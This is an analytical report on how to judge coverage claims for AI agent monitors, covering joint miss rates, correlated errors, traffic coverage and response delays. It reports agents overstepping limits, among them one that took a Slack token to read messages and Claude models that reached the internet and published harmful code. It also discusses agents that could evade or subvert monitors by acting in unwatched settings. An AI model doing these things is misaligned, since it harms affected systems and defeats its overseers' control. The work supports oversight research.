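# Judging coverage claims when AI action monitors are combined with reasoning monitors

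## What the monitors read and what a coverage claim says

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read files and send messages. It works through a task in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. Companies give such agents access to their own code and internal services, where a mistake or an act of sabotage can do real damage. To catch harmful behaviour, developers run monitors, which are automated checkers that examine an agent's work and flag anything that looks wrong. Monitors are usually language models themselves. A coverage claim is a statement that a set of monitors catches a given share of harmful behaviour. This share is fairly simple to state for one monitor, but for two it depends on how their errors overlap, among other things.

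OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, gives an example of what a monitor has to catch. A user asked the model, working as a coding agent, to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. The agent looked in the running service's settings, found its secret login token for the messaging platform Slack, and used the token to read Slack messages. Nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted the agent to take the token. This happened in a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, in which another model simulated the tools.

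AI agents can produce more text than people can keep up with. When the research organisation METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The investigators used AI to help and spent roughly $400,000 on it (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment, and measurements of the monitors' performance could help determine how much monitoring a powerful agent needs.

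### Three kinds of monitor

An action monitor sees what the agent does. In the Slack case, it would receive the user's request, the agent's commands and their output, including the lines where the token appeared, but not the agent's written reasoning. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) describes action monitors that Sinha and colleagues trained. Each one reads the user's messages, the agent's messages and the tool outputs, then writes a rationale that ends with a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The monitors are deliberately restricted to visible behaviour because an agent's written reasoning and internal states may both become unreliable evidence in future models.

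A reasoning monitor reads the chain of thought (CoT), the text a model writes as it works towards an answer or action. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, define it as an automated system that reads this text, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. In the Slack case, the model might remark in its chain of thought that the user never mentioned the token. It might instead treat the token as an ordinary part of debugging, which would give the monitor less evidence. OpenAI tests a CoT-only monitor, which reads the inputs and the chain of thought, and a full-context monitor, which also reads the tool calls and outputs. Both return a judgement about what the agent did, as an action monitor does.

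An internals monitor receives a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes and produces words, rather than the text itself. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes a monitor that takes these activations just before the agent acts and breaks them down into sparse features, components of which only a few are active at any moment. From these features, one probe, a small classifier, estimates whether the task calls for a tool, and another estimates how risky the next tool action is likely to be. The system uses both estimates to decide whether to allow the action, send it for review, or block it.

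### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A suspicion score becomes a flag only when someone sets a threshold. Suppose a developer tests an action monitor on 10,000 recorded tasks, of which 200 are known to be harmful, and flags every task that scores 7 or more. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful cases | 180 | 20 | 200 |
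| Harmless cases | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases the monitor fails to flag, here 20 out of 200, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, here 98 out of 9,800, or 1%. Lowering the threshold to 5 might cut the misses to 10 and raise the false alarms to 490, making both rates 5%. A miss rate therefore means little on its own, since a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero. OpenAI reports a true positive rate (100% minus the miss rate) and a true negative rate (100% minus the false-alarm rate), and summarises its tests with a single score that depends on both, so readers can't calculate the miss rate from that score alone.

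False alarms limit how far a developer can lower the threshold, because harmful tasks are much rarer in real use than the one in fifty in the table. If 50 of 100,000 tasks are harmful, the monitor with the threshold at 7 flags 45 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless tasks. Its miss rate is still 10%, but reviewers now open about 23 flags for each harmful task caught.

The table also presupposes that somebody knew which 200 cases were harmful without asking the monitor. In live traffic nobody does, so developers build proxy cases: constructed examples of misbehaviour that stand in for real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors on what GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes as synthetic attacks, transcripts that contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned AI might take. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies the governance of AI.)

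### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

The effect of a flag depends on when it arrives. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes blocking an agent's actions before they cause harm as a core approach. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does this with its Auto-review protocol, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside a sandbox, a closed-off work area. If it judges a command unsafe, it stops the command and sends the agent its verdict and an instruction not to try anything substantively similar.

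Other monitors work offline, reviewing transcripts after the agent has acted. Human reviewers then decide how to respond to the flagged activity. In the Slack case, a blocking monitor could have stopped the agent before it read any messages. An offline monitor could have alerted the company after the agent read them, and the company could then have replaced the token and checked what the agent did with the contents. The two monitors might have the same miss rate on the same test and still leave very different amounts of harm.

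False alarms also have different effects, since a blocking monitor interrupts legitimate work while an offline monitor takes up a reviewer's time. Korbak and colleagues note that even a high false-alarm rate can be tolerable if the model can easily generate another action to replace the flagged one, because a needless flag then does little damage.

### Joining two verdicts

The two simplest ways to combine monitors are to flag a case if either monitor flags it, or only if both do. Suppose the action monitor misses 20 of the same 200 harmful cases and a reasoning monitor also misses 20, with 5 cases missed by both. If one flag is enough, only those 5 get through, a miss rate of 2.5%. If both flags are required, every case missed by at least one monitor gets through, which is 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 cases, or 17.5%.

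The either rule misses fewer harmful cases than the both rule but raises more false alarms. If two monitors each flag 98 harmless cases, and 28 of those cases are flagged by both, the either rule produces 98 + 98 − 28 = 168 false alarms and the both rule produces 28. A developer who worries about missed harm will prefer the either rule and accept that reviewers will spend more time on false alarms. The miss rate under the either rule is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that no monitor in the combination flags.

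Real systems can apply the both rule without anyone choosing it. If one monitor's flags go through a second, stricter filter before reaching a person, a harmful case has to be flagged at both stages for the person to see it. GovAI raises this problem with Anthropic's figures. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks reach human review, and later filters can discard transcripts that a monitor had flagged. The first stage can therefore have a low miss rate while the whole pipeline has a much higher one.

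A full-context monitor combines the evidence into one verdict, so it has a single miss rate instead of two that could be multiplied.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of a system that draws on all three kinds of evidence. It had earlier monitored employees' Codex use and many of its training runs. After the Hugging Face incident and the finding that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking, it extended monitoring to all tool-using Astra traffic inside the company, including evaluations and training runs. It also paused workloads that did not yet comply. The monitor reads full trajectories, including the chain of thought, and pages people who can stop the work.

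OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system. Activation probes form layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and runs red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to defeat the system. OpenAI has also added similar monitoring to all tool use in Astra's external deployment, which takes significant compute, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). In a risk report, Anthropic lists automatic offline monitoring of its internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and separate monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

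OpenAI mostly published counts of flags, and a miss rate cannot be calculated from flags alone. Before releasing Astra, the company reran the final step of 54,218 past internal Codex tasks, once with Astra and once with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor graded each result for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. The Slack case was at this level. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73.

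The fall in flags could mean that Astra misbehaves about half as often, but some of it could come from additional misses. OpenAI judged these cases from the chain of thought, and its separate tests show that Astra's chain of thought tends to contain less incriminating evidence than Sol's. That is a loss of monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first explanation, since Astra also broke fewer restrictions in tests that looked at its actions. But the simulation did not measure how many harmful cases drew no flag, so it cannot show how much of the fall reflects better behaviour.

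OpenAI also reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. This checks the monitor against known cases, so it does give some evidence about the miss rate. GovAI observes, however, that it shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

### The claim and its premises

Suppose now that a developer has tested an action monitor and a reasoning monitor separately, and that each misses 10% of harmful cases. The developer joins them by the either rule and concludes that together they miss 1%:

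0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

In cases, the argument goes like this. Out of 1,000 harmful actions the action monitor misses 100. The reasoning monitor catches 90 of those 100, and 10 get through. Adding the second monitor has apparently cut the misses to a tenth and raised coverage from 90% to 99%. (Under the both rule the same reasoning gives a miss rate of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, so a coverage claim that leaves out the rule is incomplete.)

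The doubtful step is the one where the reasoning monitor catches 90 of the remaining 100. The developer measured its 10% miss rate on harmful cases in general, and the cases that got past the action monitor may be harder than average. The multiplication needs the two monitors' misses to be independent. Four further premises have to hold before the result describes the deployed system, and the full list is this:

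- Monitors watch all of the agent's activity. Where no monitor runs, the miss rate is 100%, whatever the tests showed elsewhere.
- The misses are independent, so that the reasoning monitor does no worse on the cases the action monitor missed than on the rest.
- The monitored system does not adapt to the monitors. Korbak and colleagues warn that most of the risk might lie in situations where a human attacker or a misaligned agent is trying to evade them.
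- The tests were numerous enough. Two misses in 20 tests and 200 misses in 2,000 both come to 10%, but they do not deserve the same confidence. In one family of its tests OpenAI withholds any result that rests on fewer than three positive cases.
- The tests resemble deployment. A miss rate on synthetic attacks carries over to real ones only so far as the two are alike, which is why GovAI asks companies to make them similar.

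monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, divide up the problem in a related way. They propose that independent evaluators working inside a developer test six separate claims about its monitoring. The first is that monitors run in every internal setting where the company uses its agents, and the second is that they would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. The third is that the monitors themselves are trusted. It has no line of its own in the list above, but it bears on both independence and adaptation, because developers often build their monitors from their own internal models.

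## The share of activity watched and the share of harm stopped

Suppose the developer's multiplication is right, and the two monitors together flag 99 of every 100 harmful actions they examine. If the developer announces this as 99% coverage, readers may think that monitors watch 99% of what the agents do, that monitors flag 99% of all harmful actions, or that the company prevents 99% of the harm. The tests support none of these claims, because they measured only the share of examined harmful actions that the monitors flag.

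Traffic coverage is the share of an agent's activity that reaches at least one monitor. It can fall well short of 100%, because a company may run agents through a coding tool, through scripts that call a model directly, in training runs, and in evaluations on a contractor's machines. A monitor built into the coding tool checks only what happens in that tool. Harmful actions elsewhere get no suspicion score, and they are also left out of the miss rate, because the developer measured that rate by giving test cases to the monitor.

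### From activity to harm

For monitoring to prevent harm, a monitor has to see the action and flag it, and then a person or a program has to respond correctly and soon enough. The share of harm stopped is therefore a product:

harm stopped = traffic coverage × detection rate × effective response rate

The detection rate is the share of watched harmful actions that at least one monitor flags, or 100% minus the joint miss rate. The effective response rate is the share of flagged harmful actions where the response prevents the harm. Multiplying these rates does not require independence, unlike multiplying two monitors' miss rates, because each rate is calculated only over the actions that passed the previous stage.

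Take a company whose monitors watch 85% of agent activity and flag 99% of the harmful actions they see, and whose staff respond effectively to 90% of those flags:

0.85 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.757

The company stops 75.7% of the harm. Out of 10,000 equally damaging actions, the losses fall like this:

| Outcome | Harmful actions |
|---|---:|
| No monitor sees the action | 1,500 |
| A monitor sees it, but none flags it | 85 |
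| A monitor flags it, but the response fails or comes too late | 842 |
| The company stops the harm | 7,573 |

Perfect detection would add only the 85 actions in the second row to those caught, and the response would still fail to stop some of them. The share of harm stopped would rise to 76.5%.

By the same arithmetic, the company would have stopped 68.9% of the harm with one monitor at 90% detection. Adding the second monitor cut the share of harm missed by detection from 10% to 1%, but the residual risk, the harm still expected after monitoring and the response to flags, fell only from about 31% to about 24%. Raising traffic coverage from 85% to 95% would do more, bringing the harm stopped to 84.6%. Improving the response rate from 90% to 95% would bring it to 79.9%. The share of harm stopped can never exceed the lowest of the coverage, detection and response rates, so a developer whose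 detection rate is already 99% has little to gain from a better detector. The formula leaves out cost, and connecting the remaining systems may be the more expensive improvement.

### Where the harm occurs

The example assumes that harm is spread evenly, so that the 85% of activity being watched contains 85% of the harm. This would be reasonable if the company left out a random 15% of its traffic, perhaps to save computing costs. It is less plausible when the unwatched part consists of particular systems, such as a new training setup that nobody has connected to the monitors yet.

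Let w be the traffic coverage, and let k be the rate of harmful actions in unwatched activity divided by the rate in watched activity. The share of harmful actions that a monitor sees is then

w / (w + k(1 − w))

When k is 1, the share of harmful actions that are watched equals w, the share of all actions that are watched. When k is 5, an unwatched action is five times as likely to be harmful as a watched one. With w at 0.85, this share then falls to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.75), or about 53% of harmful actions. The table uses 85% traffic coverage and a 90% response rate throughout.

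| Relative rate of harm in unwatched activity (k) | Harmful actions that a monitor sees | Harm stopped at 99% detection | Harm stopped at perfect detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 91.9% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 73.9% | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 53.1% | 47.3% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 36.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% |

A developer that connects its riskiest systems first can push k below 1, which makes the even-spread figure too pessimistic. But k can also rise without the developer intending it. A system set up in a hurry may lack a monitor and also have other faults. A misaligned agent that knows where the monitors run has a reason to act elsewhere.

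Four incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026 show how harm can concentrate where protection is weaker. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the same outside partner had built all the evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

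The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models, as is standard for such evaluations. Anthropic later found that the classifiers it uses with another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. They stopped none of the harm because they were not running. Three cases are far too few to establish a general detection rate, but a much larger test would not have changed the outcome.

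The table also gives every harmful action the same weight. If some do more damage than others, each should be weighted by the damage it does. A company could stop 90% of harmful actions but much less than 90% of the harm, because one very damaging action in an unwatched system can outweigh hundreds of small ones that the monitors catch.

### Counting the activity

Traffic coverage depends on what the developer counts. If a developer's agents run 900 short sessions of 10 actions each and 100 long sessions of 1,000 actions each, monitoring only the short sessions covers 90% of sessions but about 8% of actions (9,000 out of 109,000). Long sessions give an agent more opportunities to do harm, so actions are probably the better unit. But a count of actions gives reading a file the same weight as deleting a database.

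The monitor's records also cannot show the total amount of activity, because they contain only what reached the monitor. Someone has to get the total from another source, such as the servers that run the models, and work out which traffic comes from agents.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise that had this as a main aim. An employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), METR estimated that, as of July, 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, as was about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic through the Responses API (an interface that lets software call OpenAI's models) from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

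OpenAI has since said that it patched every vulnerability from the exercise that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, so the July estimates apply to an earlier version than the one that now covers all tool-using Astra traffic. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) notes that METR did not establish the expanded version's coverage.

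The width of the range for API traffic has a large effect on the estimated share of harm stopped. With the detection and response rates from the invented example, traffic coverage of 75% gives 66.8% of harm stopped, and 94% gives 83.8%. That difference is 17 percentage points, while raising detection from 99% to 100% added less than one. METR also described the uncertainty as substantial in both directions, so the true figure could lie outside the range. Eligible traffic is also only an upper limit on what a monitor examined.

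Combining the two estimates into one figure for the company requires knowing how much traffic each class carried. If the classes were equal in size, the total would be between about 87% and 97%. If most of the traffic went through Codex, the total would be close to 99%, even though between 6% and 25% of the activity in the other class was not eligible.

### Incidents outside the search

Anthropic's search for the incidents described above missed one because it left out some of the relevant transcripts. In July 2026 the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, and found three incidents. Anthropic wanted to disclose them quickly and had relied on an AI agent for the search, but the agent missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. The company came across this set in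 August, while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

The first scan seems to have worked well on the transcripts it covered. It found three incidents, and a later, much wider search found no others of similar severity in those transcripts. But the scan found only 75% of the four known incidents. Analyzing the scanned transcripts better would not have caught the fourth, because its transcript was not among them. Nobody could have seen this problem from the scan's results, which would have been the same whether the unscanned transcripts contained no incidents or fifty.

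Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, as well as training environments, logs of subagents (agents that other agents start) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

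This is much better evidence than the first scan gave that few or no such incidents remain. It still depends on the first stage, since Claude never reviewed transcripts where that stage detected no sign of internet access. The two stages form a both rule, so the search finds an incident only if it passes both. Four known incidents are also a small test for a search of this size.

The search also came too late to prevent anything, since about seven months passed between the January incident and its discovery. In its July report, Anthropic said that monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Searching old transcripts can raise the share of incidents that a company eventually learns about and help prevent similar ones, but it does not raise the share of harm stopped in the incidents it finds.

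### From a flag to a response

The effective response rate for actions that a monitor has flagged can be only 90% even when each step of the response succeeds at least 95% of the time. Suppose later filters pass on 95% of correct flags, reviewers recognise 97% of those as harmful, and the company acts in time on 98% of the cases they recognise. The effective response rate is then 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 90%.

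How fast a response must be depends on how quickly the harm happens. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after the review began, up to 2.8 hours after the behaviour started.

The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If damage occurred at an even pace, stopping a run after 2.8 hours would prevent 72% of the damage in a 10-hour run and 92% in a 34-hour run. But damage is rarely so even. An agent that leaks a secret in its first minute, for example, has done all of that harm before a reviewer opens the transcript. A blocking monitor avoids this delay.

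Detection and response can also pull against each other. The action monitor in the earlier invented example had a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% at a threshold of 7, and 5% for both at a threshold of 5. Consider 100,000 tasks of which 50 are harmful, and suppose that the reviewers have time to open 2,000 flags:

- At a threshold of 7, the monitor flags 45 harmful tasks and about 1,000 harmless ones. The reviewers can open them all, so they see all 45.
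- At a threshold of 5, it flags about 47 harmful tasks and about 5,000 harmless ones. If the reviewers pick 2,000 of these at random, they see about 19 of the harmful ones.

The lower threshold halves the miss rate, but the reviewers see fewer than half as many harmful tasks. They could avoid this loss by opening the highest-scoring tasks first, because they would still see every task above the old threshold. The extra flags would then help only to the extent that the reviewers had time to open them. Adding a second monitor under the either rule also raises the detection rate and lengthens the queue, so a developer cannot assume that the response rate it measured with one monitor will stay the same with two.

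### What outsiders ask developers to show

GovAI's report on offline monitoring makes five recommendations to companies, and most of them correspond to a part of the formula. GovAI asks them to:

- report the fraction of model outputs that they monitor, across different types of deployment;
- report the fraction of synthetic attack transcripts that their monitoring pipeline sends to human review;
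- report the fraction of those reviewed transcripts that reviewers escalate;
- report the time between an attack and its detection;
- make sure that the synthetic attacks are similar to hypothetical real ones.

The breakdown by deployment type lets readers check the assumption that harm is evenly spread by trying other guesses about where it occurs, which a single total does not allow. Suppose a company's coding tool carries 90% of its agent traffic and has 99% of it monitored, while evaluations carry the other 10% and have 20% monitored. Overall traffic coverage is then 91%, but if half of all harmful actions occur in the evaluations, monitors cover only about 60% of them.

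With the figures for human review and escalation, readers can trace attacks through the whole pipeline. If monitors flag 99% of synthetic attacks, the pipeline sends 90% of all the attacks to a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, then 72% of the attacks lead to an escalation. Publishing only the 99% would hide most of the attacks that are not escalated. The time to detection helps show whether an escalation could still have prevented harm. It needs to appear next to the share of attacks that nobody detected, because those have no detection time and drop out of the average. GovAI's list does not include what the company does after an escalation or how long that takes, so the five items would narrow down the effective response rate without fully determining it.

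Even some of these figures would be a considerable advance. As far as GovAI is aware, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published information about their offline monitoring, and outsiders cannot judge from it how well the monitoring works overall.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with inside access try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. From this approach, monika_j and Hobbhahn derive six claims about monitoring. The one about coverage allows no exceptions, so an evaluator can refute it by finding one internal setting without a monitor, however little traffic it carries. A company that watches 99% of its activity would fail if the other 1% came from such a setting. This standard is harsh if harm occurs at random, since the company would miss only about 1%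 of it, but it makes more sense if an agent might seek out the unmonitored setting.

A detection rate measured on synthetic attacks doesn't settle monika_j and Hobbhahn's claim that the monitors are trusted, because a monitor could behave well in a test and still withhold a flag in a real case. They also want to know whether people would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. They deliberately exclude sandboxes, blocking and other ways to contain damage. A developer could therefore satisfy their claims about detection and still stop little harm if its agents act faster than its staff can respond.

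Testing only the finished model cannot answer these questions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, such as whether monitors cover all deployments and how the company responds to concerning behaviour. The exercise at OpenAI gives an idea of the access needed. The two researchers could see the company's code, the monitor's prompts and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They investigated what share of agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring, a possibility that a detection rate does not account for. Even with this access, METR's estimate for API traffic spanned 19 percentage points.

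In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a writer on AI risk, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. For example, "Our monitors have 99% coverage" leaves open what the 99% is a share of. An evaluator could do more with a claim that, in October, monitors examined at least 95% of agent actions in every internal system and staff stopped 90% of test attacks within an hour of the first harmful action.

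## Why two miss rates cannot simply be multiplied

The 99% detection rate used to calculate harm stopped came from multiplying two 10% miss rates, which is correct only if the monitors' misses are independent. Testing each monitor separately gives no evidence of whether they are. An exact formula gives the gap between the product and the true joint miss rate, and since the 1980s software engineers have studied what makes that gap large or small.

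### The product and the covariance

For each harmful case, let A equal 1 if the action monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor catches it, and let R record the same for the reasoning monitor. The average of A over all harmful cases is the action monitor's miss rate, a, and the average of R is the reasoning monitor's miss rate, r. The product AR equals 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of A and R, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is the average of (A − a)(R − r). Multiplying out the brackets gives the average of AR minus ar, and therefore

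joint miss rate = a × r + covariance

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a survey of systems that run several differently built programs side by side, derives the same equation for the chance that two programs fail together. Multiplying the miss rates amounts to assuming that the covariance in that equation is zero.

The joint miss rate also equals a × c, where c is the conditional miss rate, the share of the action monitor's misses that the reasoning monitor misses too. In the earlier example with 200 harmful cases, each monitor missed 20, including 5 that both missed. The conditional miss rate is therefore 5 out of 20, or 25%, and the joint miss rate is 10% × 25%, or 2.5%. Multiplying the two monitors' miss rates gives 1%, so the covariance is 1.5 percentage points. The correlation between their misses is only about 0.17, where 1 would mean they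 always miss the same cases. Most people would call that weak, but it makes the joint miss rate two and a half times the product of the two miss rates.

Without any information about dependence, the two miss rates still set limits. Both monitors can't miss more cases than the better one misses alone, and if the miss rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable:

max(0, a + r − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(a, r)

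For two monitors that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate can lie anywhere from 0 to 10%.

| Conditional miss rate | Covariance (percentage points) | Joint miss rate | Missed by both, out of 1,000 harmful cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | −1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10% (independence) | 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 25% | +1.5 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 50% | +4.0 | 5% | 50 |
| 100% | +9.0 | 10% | 100 |

Assuming independence gives a figure near the favourable end of this range. The true joint miss rate can be at most one percentage point lower than the product, but up to nine points higher. A developer that knows only the two separate miss rates can be certain only that the pair catches at least 90% of harmful cases, which the action monitor already did alone. A developer that ran both monitors on the same cases can get a better estimate by counting the cases that both missed, though it needs enough cases for the count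 to be reliable.

Overlap has the opposite effect under the both rule, where more shared misses mean fewer harmful cases get through. Overlap also affects false alarms. Under the either rule, two monitors with false-alarm rates of 1% will together flag between 1% and 2% of harmless cases, and 1.99% if their false alarms are independent. If the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, a developer who uses the either rule and assumes independence will underestimate how many harmful cases get through and overestimate the reviewers' workload.

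### Cases that are hard for both monitors

Engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, an idea from the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if they disagreed. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, so that the chance of several versions failing together would be roughly the product of their individual failure rates.

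Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow, even if the teams really do work independently. They imagined a large population of programmers, any of whom might get the job. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on x. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors, and later writers call it difficulty. If a company picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one programmer has no influence on the other. Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

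chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is never negative and is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Independent work therefore produces independent failures only in that unlikely case.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another a 60% chance. Somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but the chance of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6², or 26% instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but if the first lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely to apply, so the second is more likely to land tails too.

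The same reasoning applies to monitors if harmful cases take the place of inputs and monitors take the place of programs. Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy, so that each monitor misses only 2% of them, and 10% are hard, so that each misses 82%. Each monitor's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%, which is 10%. Suppose also that the monitors' errors are independent within each class. Out of 10,000 harmful cases, the misses are then:

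| | Harmful cases | Action monitor misses | Both monitors miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy cases | 9,000 | 180 | 4 |
| Hard cases | 1,000 | 820 | 672 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 1,000 | 676 |

The joint miss rate is 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% that multiplication gives. The reasoning monitor catches only about a third of the cases that the action monitor misses, not the nine tenths the developer expected. It is no less accurate than before, but it misses 68% of these cases, compared with 10% in the developer's test, because the set is much harder. Hard cases make up 10% of all harmful cases but 82% of those that the action monitor misses.

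Adding more monitors of the same kind helps slowly. A third would bring the joint miss rate down to 5.5%, and the developer would need twelve to get below 1%. Eckhardt and Lee found something similar for programs that vote, using a plausible but invented spread of difficulty. Five versions reduced the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, but would have reduced it by more than five orders if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, instead of the five needed under independence.

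A low miss rate does not protect against this error. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example in which a program fails on 0.58% of demands (occasions when a system has to act). Two such programs fail together on 0.37% of demands, which is 110 times the product of their failure rates. Most demands in the example never cause a failure, and the failures cluster on a few demands that most programs get wrong. Monitors could develop the same pattern as they improve, if developers fix the easy misses first. The joint miss rate would fall, but a growing share of each monitor's remaining misses would be cases that the other monitor also finds hard.

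Even a very small hard class can make a claim of 99% coverage false. Suppose that 1% of harmful cases are invisible to both monitors, and that each independently misses about 9.1% of the rest. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate is 1.8%. Improving the monitors on the other 99% of cases cannot bring the joint rate below 1%.

A developer can partly correct for difficulty by reporting miss rates for each class of case. In the easy-and-hard population, multiplying the two miss rates within each class and adding the results, weighted by class size, gives 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, the correct rate. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that a regulator use a sum like this as a claim limit, meaning the developer may not claim a lower failure rate. They don't treat it as an estimate, because difficulty usually varies within a class too, which makes the true rate higher.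 The method also depends on choosing classes that separate easy cases from hard ones. If the developer sorted its cases by programming language and a tenth of the cases in each language were hard, both monitors would miss 10% of the cases in every class, and the sum would again be 1%.

### Monitors with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that one difficulty function describes both programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If the teams must use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing, then an input that is difficult under method A may be easy under method B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

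chance that both fail = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Covariance, unlike variance, can be negative, so two programs or monitors may do better together than independence would predict. Suppose that the action monitor misses 2% of one half of the harmful cases and 18% of the other half, and that the reasoning monitor misses 18% of the first half and 2% of the second. Each misses 10% overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives 1%. If their misses are independent within each half, the joint miss rate is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36%, which is about a third of that.

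Real monitors will probably share some of their hard cases. To see how much this affects the result, return to monitors that miss 82% of their hard cases and 2% of the rest. A tenth of all cases is hard for each monitor, but it need not be the same tenth. Let s be the share of all harmful cases that are hard for both. Working through the four possible combinations gives

joint miss rate = 0.36% + 0.64 × s

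| Cases that are hard for both monitors (s) | Joint miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.36% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer when s is 1%, the overlap expected by chance if the two hard tenths are unrelated. Each additional percentage point of shared hard cases adds 0.64 percentage points to the joint miss rate.

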